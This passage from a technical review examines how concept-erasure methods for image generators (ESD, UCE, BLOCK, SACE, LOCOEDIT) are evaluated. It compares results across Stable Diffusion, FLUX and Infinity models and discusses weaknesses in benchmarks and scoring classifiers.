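A tester can look for the difference without such a search by making the edit at several strengths and comparing the images the model generates from the concept's name. The study used 25 images per concept. At each strength, it averaged the images' CLIP embeddings and measured the distance between that average and the unedited model's.

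With gradient ascent and Task Vector, the distance kept growing roughly in proportion to the strength, and the model often drew the same replacement. With ESD, the distance levelled off and the pictures were more varied, much like what the model draws from an empty prompt. This fits the theory, under which a model that still follows the prompt but can't draw a church should draw the nearest thing it can, while one that ignores the prompt could draw anything.

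Both patterns have other explanations. An edit that maps churches to lighthouses would produce consistent lighthouses without removing anything, and the paper acknowledges that avoidance can look like this. A steadily growing distance might also mean that the whole model is getting worse, which is plausible for gradient ascent given its score on unrelated concepts. Tracing a few unrelated concepts at the same strengths would help rule that out.

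Whether an edit removes a model's ability to draw a concept or only breaks the link from the prompt matters most when other people will train the model further. If the ability is intact, fine-tuning may only have to restore the link. He and colleagues tested only UCE and ReFACT, so it remains to be tested whether removing the ability would survive fine-tuning better.

### Most tests use one old model

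Many results in the literature come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that, as of September 2026, runs twelve erasure techniques through one shared procedure and scores them with nine metrics. One metric measures how often the concept survives on I2P, three measure resistance to attack, three measure picture quality and two measure how well other concepts survive. Each run saves its full settings, which makes comparisons between methods easier to check.

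Eleven of the twelve techniques target Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the other uses a safety-tuned variant. Users can load other models, but Mansi and colleagues list Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL as future work. The public leaderboard covers only nudity, so a method's place on it is evidence about one concept in one model. In other recent work, Kim and colleagues use version 1.4 for their main tests but extend them to SDXL and FLUX.1-dev in an appendix.

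#### Newer diffusion and autoregressive models

In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) tested two newer diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev, and two sizes of Infinity. Infinity is autoregressive, which means it predicts each piece of a picture from the earlier ones. It starts with a single token for the whole picture and adds detail at increasing resolutions.

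The BLOCK method replaces the layer that passes text information to the image generator. The new layer copies the old one but represents each token with a few active features out of a large set. To erase a concept, BLOCK redirects the features that the concept's name activates so that they produce the output for an empty prompt.

The style classifier from UnlearnCanvas, an existing benchmark, recognised the requested style in only 2% to 6% of the unedited models' pictures, because it was trained on pictures from an older version of Stable Diffusion. It would therefore have scored an edit that did nothing as at least 94% successful. Kumar and colleagues switched to LLaVA, which recognised the style in 84 of 89 pictures where two people had both seen it. This check measures how often LLaVA misses a style that is present, but not how often it reports one that is absent.

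They report success as the share of pictures in which LLaVA no longer recognises the concept. The table turns this round to show how often it still does, next to the unedited model:

| Model and concept | Unedited | UCE | LOCOEDIT | BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5, styles | 62% | 38% | 59% | 30% |
| FLUX, styles | 32% | 33% | 34% | 11% |
| Infinity-2B, styles | 39% | 31% | 19% | 13% |
| Infinity-8B, styles | 63% | 23% | 20% | 15% |
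| SD 3.5, objects | 94% | 16% | 62% | 32% |
| FLUX, objects | 95% | 13% | 64% | 7% |
| Infinity-2B, objects | 96% | 28% | 14% | 9% |
| Infinity-8B, objects | 96% | 25% | 11% | 10% |

On FLUX, UCE's reported success rate for styles is 67%, about the same as the 68% the unedited model would have scored. BLOCK, however, reduced styles on FLUX, and it did best in every row except objects in Stable Diffusion 3.5, where UCE left half as many objects as BLOCK.

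Which of the two older methods works better depends on the model. UCE was far better than LOCOEDIT at removing objects from the two diffusion models, but LOCOEDIT did better on both versions of Infinity. This may be partly because Kumar and colleagues had to adapt LOCOEDIT for the diffusion models. Even so, anyone who chose between the methods based on one model's results would have chosen the worse one for the other kind of model.

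They also removed up to ten concepts in sequence. As the number of edits grew, a combined score for removal and preservation dropped sharply for UCE and LOCOEDIT but only gradually for BLOCK, so the first edit would need to be tested again after the tenth.

BLOCK's results depend on what its new layer was trained on. When Kumar and colleagues trained the layer on five of the ten styles in Stable Diffusion 3.5, the edited model still produced a recognisable style in 29% of pictures for those five and 47% for the other five.

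#### One method on three models

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SACE*, worked only on Infinity. They argue that the model fixes nearly all of a prompt's content at the first resolution, so their method changes only that stage. Applying methods from diffusion models at every resolution produced broken pictures, so they restricted those methods to the first one too. This is how often the concept was still present in pictures from Infinity-8B, with people judging nudity and automatic classifiers the rest:

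| Method | Nudity | Van Gogh's style | Church |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 97.7% | 64% | 97% |
| ESD-x | 7.2% | 48% | 93% |
| UCE | 51.7% | 18% | 95% |
| S-VARE | 80.9% | 46% | 88% |
| SACE | 17.5% | 8% | 65% |

Yang and colleagues rebuilt S-VARE, an earlier method for autoregressive models, because its code was not public. ESD-x removed the most nudity but badly damaged the model, roughly doubling its FID on general captions. No method came close to removing churches. SACE did best, at 65%, which Yang and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

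A result on one model can barely carry over to another. When used to erase churches, UCE left them recognisable in 95% of pictures from Infinity-8B, compared with 4% from Stable Diffusion and 63% from FLUX in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Differences in scorers and prompts can hardly account for a gap that wide.

The 95% figure may not be UCE's true limit on Infinity-8B. Kumar and colleagues found that UCE left objects recognisable in only 25% of pictures from the same model, though they tested other objects and adapted the method in their own way. Any report of a result for UCE on Infinity-8B should therefore also include the version of UCE and its settings. Settings may not transfer even within one model family. Yang and colleagues had to give preservation more weight in SACE's training objective before using the method on the smaller Infinity-2B.
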